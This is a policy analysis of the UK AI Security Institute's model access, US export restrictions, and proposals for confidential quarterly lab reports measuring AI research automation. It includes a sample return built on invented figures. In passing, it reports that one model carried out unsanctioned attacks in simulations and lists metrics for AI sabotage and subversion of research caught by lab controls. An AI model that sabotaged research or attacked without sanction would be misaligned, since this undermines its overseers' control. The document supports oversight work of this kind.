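American restrictions had been tightening since the export-control order against Anthropic in June. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use the two labs' new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

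Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add international partners. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra.

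On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official said the US made the request because it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and because "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, which fits that account only if the Americans had finished testing it early or had made an exception.

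The security argument has some merit. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is more dangerous before governments have made repairs, and every extra holder is another place it could leak from. But AISI's tests also find weaknesses for the labs to fix, so delaying the tests delays some of those fixes.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on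 Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). By 25 November AISI had not published an evaluation of any model released after the reversal, but this is only weak evidence that access has been slow to return, because AISI does not write up every test.

### The missing bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would make the labs' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers. AISI is still a directorate of the technology department, and its access to models remains voluntary.

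The government appears to have shelved the idea. When an MP asked in May 2026 how it was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan listed AISI's expertise, a wider AI assurance industry, and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. He did not mention a bill. The legal change planned for October was a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, as Butcher describes, but would not give AISI a right to see models.

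Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor its possible precursors. This monitoring could produce the evidence a foresight unit lacks, but private members' bills seldom pass without the government's support.

Kyle's bill would have protected AISI if a lab withdrew the access it had agreed to give. It would not have settled September's dispute, because an American company cannot obey a British demand for a model if its own government has forbidden the export. British law would have the most power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its American parent company owns the models.

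### Independent measurement, by permission

AISI helps forecasters most by choosing its own tasks and running them itself. It keeps many of the questions private, so labs cannot train their models on them. Its results also make the public record less dependent on METR, whose tests dominated Costa's audit. For cyber time horizons, AISI is only a partial check on METR because it uses its own tasks but METR's method.

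Dependence on the labs does not seem to have stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable findings about their models. It published an account of the Mythos 5 incident, and in September it reported that OpenAI's Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month after AISI's account of the incident appeared, but the American restrictions are enough to explain that, and in October the company published its own account alongside a further one from AISI.

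A delay of a few weeks would do little damage to a long-run trend, because AISI can test a model after release and still plot it at the right date. Until AISI tests the model, the line of best scores stays flat at its newest end, which is the part a forecaster extends. If the missing model comes from the leading lab, the delay can look like a slowdown in AI. AISI could prevent this mistake by marking on its charts when a leading model is missing. Refusing access is worse than delaying it, since AISI would then have to use the public version, with its safeguards on, or have no result.

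Like the American framework, AISI's early access mostly covers models that labs intend to release. There is no public evidence that AISI routinely tests models that labs keep for their own research. California's disaster agency is legally entitled to risk summaries about those models, though it has no testers. AISI, which does have testers, has no such right.

### What a smaller country could copy

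Few governments will spend £66 million a year on testing, but much of what AISI has built is free. It released Inspect, its software for testing language models, in April 2024, followed by dozens of ready-made evaluations and, in 2026, parts of its wider research system. Another of its tools saves computing by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. According to the British technology department (DSIT, 2026), AISI also shares its methods through an international network of measurement bodies and agreements with individual countries, including Australia.

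A small team could start with open-weight models, which it can download without permission from a lab or the White House and whose safeguards it can remove cheaply. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, the best closed model on sale would have a time horizon 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the open one, or 2 to 3.4 times as long if it doubles every four months.

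Somebody with access to the closed models still has to measure the gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025. The small country would therefore depend on AISI for one number, updated every few months, instead of on each lab for its models. It would also have to allow for how far the labs' internal models are ahead of their released ones, which this method cannot detect.

Testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards off is risky without enough resources, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. A team without AISI's engineers could leave that work to larger institutes and measure how well models do software, research and office tasks. Mistakes in those tests would do less harm, and the tasks matter more to most scenarios.

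## Proposals for confidential reports on the future of AI

AISI tests finished models but seems to lack the labs' figures for the compute used to develop them. In June 2023, the same week that three labs promised Britain early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* warned that access alone might not give the government enough foresight. It proposed that labs also send officials written reports on their training runs. Later American proposals extend this idea to regular reports on where AI is heading, and researchers have worked out what such reports could measure. Together, this work supplies most of the questions for a quarterly form.

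### Who would report, and to whom

Mulani and Whittlestone interviewed lab staff and British officials, including some from GO-Science. Under their plan, labs would voluntarily submit a report on each unusually large or general model, ideally at least a month before training began, and a fuller one at least a month before release. The reports would give the planned compute, the chips and their location, and the results of every evaluation, which could include tests that the government lacked the skill to run. The British government has since received early access to models, but there is no public sign that it has received these reports.

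*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), co-written by several Google DeepMind employees, proposes that only governments receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Independent experts would receive information on risks and safeguards, and so would other developers if they also contributed. This rewards a lab for sharing safety findings, but not for sharing its training plans, which a forecaster needs more. The paper also suggests that labs pay a deposit on joining and recover it in stages for taking part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a company that spends billions on training.

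The plan closest to a foresight unit's work is in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The paper proposes that Congress make CAISI a "frontier analysis unit". Companies would voluntarily send CAISI confidential reports on the future of AI under their existing agreements. Every quarter, CAISI would report to the National Security Adviser, the Cabinet and some congressional leaders, with a classified annex.

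Mahmood's main example of a failure of foresight is the shortage of electricity for data centres, which a small office could have predicted by extending public trends. The example supports hiring analysts more than it supports collecting confidential reports. The plan would also make CAISI the industry's "front door" for requests such as deregulation, so a lab might shape its forecast to support its requests.

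The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, would place CAISI staff inside the labs. In an August 2026 report, it also asked labs to disclose much more, including how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how they divide their compute. It prefers public disclosure, which would help British and OECD forecasters who could not read a classified American annex. IFP argues that rival labs already understand most of the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would change little.

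But IFP opposes a legal duty to disclose these metrics, and would have the law require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents. It relies on lab employees and industry bodies to revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the design of GPT-3. The American telephone trials give reason to doubt this would work, since companies filed patchy reports even when a regulator encouraged reporting. One bill that IFP supports, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. Officials would then learn of changes in capability as well as dangers, although labs would dispute what counts as material.

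OpenAI accepts more compulsion than IFP does. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework proposes that labs share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and that assessors certified by CAISI check them periodically. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, adds that the law should require labs to track this progress publicly. Kolt and colleagues write that no developer wants to expose itself unless its rivals must do the same, and a duty on every lab solves that problem. OpenAI also has other interests here, since its blueprint would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal one and let a lab release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it.

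Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to consider compulsory standardised reporting to governments and auditors in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The reports are meant to help officials judge how likely this is, notice when it starts, and check whether people still control the research.

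### Fourteen measures of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed set of questions and rates how commercially or politically sensitive each of its 14 metrics would be for a lab.

| Metric | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research skills | Low |
| The same tests, comparing AI, people, and both together | Low to moderate |
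| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a lab's controls catch | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misbehaviour such as deception | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Staff opinions of how much AI speeds up their work | Low |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate |
| Defects in work produced by AI | Moderate to high |
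| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| How the lab divides its compute | High |
| Compute's share of research spending (capital share) | Moderate |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

They suggest that governments confidentially collect four of the 14 metrics, perhaps as industry totals: compute distribution, capital share, AI use in high-stakes decisions, and subversion incidents. The first three would help forecasters, as would researcher time, which they recommend that labs track themselves. Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, so forecasters still have to judge whether it will continue.

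**Compute distribution.** A lab would report how much compute it used for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for running its own AI agents, and for customers. Labs already log most of this to control costs, and software could label each job by use. If a lab's own agents use more and more compute relative to customers, AI is probably doing more of the research.

A lab that wanted to hide automation could label its agents' work as experiments. An auditor could limit this by inspecting a random sample of jobs, and officials could compare the lab's reported total compute with its chips and electricity use. Officials would need figures for every category, because compute moves between them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model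 fell by 59%, but an increase on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that research had slowed sharply.

**Capital share** is the cost of compute for research and development as a percentage of all research and development spending. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but larger training runs or more expensive chips would also raise it. Labs can calculate it from their accounts, using the tax definition of research.

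Accounting choices can change the result even when labs report honestly. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it also counts $1 billion of stock awarded to researchers, the capital share drops to 67%. The form would therefore have to specify how to treat stock awards and how to price chips that a company makes for itself.

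Chan, Winter and colleagues want a more detailed breakdown of spending on people, experiments and running AI that does research. Forecasters need it to estimate *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Existing central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are based on limited data.

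To see why the split matters, suppose that software efficiency has doubled twice while human research effort has doubled once. An analyst who counts only people gets an *r* of 2. But if AI agents did enough work for total research effort to have doubled twice, *r* is only 1, the threshold between acceleration and decline. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A workday of agent time may not be worth a workday of human labour, but leaving it out could badly distort the estimate.

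**AI use in high-stakes decisions.** Whenever a lab approved a major training run, divided compute among teams or decided to release a model, the staff involved would record in a short survey whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation they adopted without significant change, and how closely anyone checked its work. The lab could add the survey to its existing approval process.

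Staff could easily understate AI's part, since few managers want to admit that a machine made their decision. A lab could also classify fewer decisions as high-stakes. Still, the metric covers a part of research that may be among the last to be automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI could do almost every research task while the time people took to choose a direction still limited progress. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically and barely change the other figures. OpenAI reported that in August high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output.

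**Researcher time.** Software would sort what researchers do on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and checking its work. The lab would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. The software would miss work done off screen, such as thinking on a walk, and it would raise privacy problems. A lab could also disguise automation by classifying time spent checking an agent's code as ordinary programming.

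Records of how researchers spend their time help forecasters interpret reported increases in code output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In one standard economic model, if other work stays the same, output is multiplied by the factor by which code increased, raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With eight times the code, output doubles if coding is a third of the work (8^(1/3) = 2) and is 2.8 times as high if coding is half. A record of researchers' time before they had agents would help determine which share to use.

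Asking staff how much faster they work is easier but less reliable. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overrated their gains. Controlled trials have also become harder to run. METR (2026) found in February that 30% to 50% of developers in its study withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the study missed tasks where AI probably helps most.

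### A sample quarterly return

The table below combines these proposals into a form for one lab, filled in with invented figures. The training plans come from Mulani and Whittlestone, the quarterly timetable from Mahmood, the comparison of internal and public models from IFP, and the four metrics from Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

| Question (invented answers) | Return for 31 March 2027 | Return for 30 June 2027 |
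|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the quarter, 10^27 operations | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| – training | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| – experiments and evaluation | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| – internal AI agents | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| – customers | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Capital share | 78% | 81% |
| Researchers' time spent directing or checking AI | 35% | 45% |
| Major decisions that adopted an AI recommendation largely unchanged | 2 of 20 | 5 of 22 |
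| Start of next large training run | 1 May 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Model released this quarter: first staff use | 1 September 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
| Model released this quarter: public release | 1 February 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
| Time horizon of best internal model (50% success) | 60 to 100 hours | 90 to 160 hours |
| Forecast of next quarter's compute, 10^27 operations | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Chance of a 500-hour time horizon by 31 March 2028 | 30% | 45% |

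A unit would first check the lab's earlier forecast against its actual use. The lab predicted 9.5 units of compute for the second quarter and used 10.0, so the forecast was 5% too low. After a few years, the unit could use such errors to correct the lab's forecasts, as researchers did for Norwegian oil companies. The dates show that staff had access to each released model five months before the public did, so the lab's internal lead held steady.

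The largest change is in compute for internal agents, which rose to two and a half times its earlier level while training compute stayed the same. This could mean that AI is taking over more of the research. Alternatively, the lab may have temporarily moved spare chips to its agents after delaying the start of its training run from May to August, much as OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other models.

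The other answers only partly help distinguish between these explanations. Capital share would rise in either case, because the lab bought more compute while its other research spending hardly changed. Researchers spent more time directing and checking AI, which fits lasting automation, but they would also do so if they had spare chips to use for a few months. The number of decisions that followed AI advice more than doubled, but there were so few decisions that this could easily be chance.

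An analyst could ask the lab what the agents were doing and then wait for the third return. If training starts in August and agents still use about 2.0 units in the following quarter, the increase is probably lasting. If their use falls back towards 0.8, the delay explains most of the increase. Until then, the unit should treat the lab's jump from 30% to 45% as a reason to ask more questions, and keep the earlier forecast for scoring in March 2028.

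The time horizons need similar caution. The middle values of the ranges suggest growth of about 1.5 times in three months, but the ranges allow for anything from no growth to 2.7 times. Real returns would probably have ranges at least this wide. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Measuring a 100-hour horizon would require new tasks that each take a skilled person weeks to complete.

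### Should the return be compulsory?

Mulani and Whittlestone chose voluntary reports partly because compulsory ones might contain less information, and of lower quality. A lab that reports only what the law requires would probably leave out its doubts about its numbers. But a lab that reports voluntarily can stop in the quarter when its report matters most. A law could require labs to report dates, compute and spending, because an auditor can check these against records. Probabilities and explanations depend on goodwill, and would be more useful if labs gave them voluntarily under a promise that no regulator would see them.

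A compulsory return could also discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues warn that if labs must disclose the results of safety tests, some may avoid rigorous ones. They propose protecting labs from legal liability for what they report, and Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how officials will use the information. The sample return mostly avoids the problem because the time horizon is the only item that needs a test. The agency could choose that test itself and accept "not tested" as an answer, so officials would at least know what information was missing.

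Outside assessors, whom OpenAI and both Chan papers support, could catch a lab that understated its automation to avoid government intervention.

### Leaks, share prices and duplicate forms

A rival that read the sample return would learn when a lab's next big model was due. Mulani and Whittlestone propose limiting full reports to a few trusted officials and agreeing rules with the labs for sharing each item. These rules could resemble the Traffic Light Protocol that American cybersecurity officials use, which colour-codes information to show how widely it may be shared. Reporting ranges would also help, since a forecaster loses little if the return gives the quarter in which a training run starts instead of the exact day. Any totals the agency published would have to pass a confidentiality test such as the p-percent rule.

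The return has also become valuable to investors, because Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Someone who knew in June that a training run had slipped by three months could sell before the market found out. American law already forbids federal officials to trade on such information, but the $15,000 ethics exemption would let them hold a small stake even in a lab whose returns they read. The unit should ban its staff from owning shares in labs or their main suppliers, and should publish any totals at a time announced in advance, as statistical agencies do with figures that move markets.

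Being publicly listed also affects what a lab is willing to write. A confidential forecast much bolder than the company's public statements could become evidence if shareholders sued, so the company's lawyers may insist that the forecast match those statements. A government pledge to use the reports only for statistics would ease this worry, but it could not protect the lab's own copy.

Large labs will soon have to file reports with California, New York and the EU, besides answering requests from CAISI, AISI and METR. Mulani and Whittlestone warned in 2023 that identical requests from several bodies could reduce the quality of the answers, and proposed a single recipient. OpenAI's federal framework would merge the American requirements, but not the European ones. It would be simpler for every agency to define training compute the same way and accept the same figure, much as one PharmaScan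 entry serves several British health bodies.

### Who would read the returns?

CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff in March 2026, according to Mahmood. The Commerce Secretary had given it six broad jobs, and the White House's AI Action Plan recommended 15 more tasks. Mahmood proposes a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. IFP proposes at least $84 million and has called for 184 staff. It expects that coordinating a response to automated AI research would take far more.

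Reading the returns would take much less. Five labs filing quarterly would produce 20 returns a year. If an analyst spent two weeks checking each one and questioning the lab, the work would take 40 weeks, roughly one full-time job. Mulani and Whittlestone's plan called for a policy manager and two subject experts, perhaps on secondment. The experts would have to know enough about training to suspect that a jump in agents' compute came from spare chips rather than automation. Their time would also need to be protected from CAISI's other work, because an urgent request to test a new model would usually take priority over a quarterly form.
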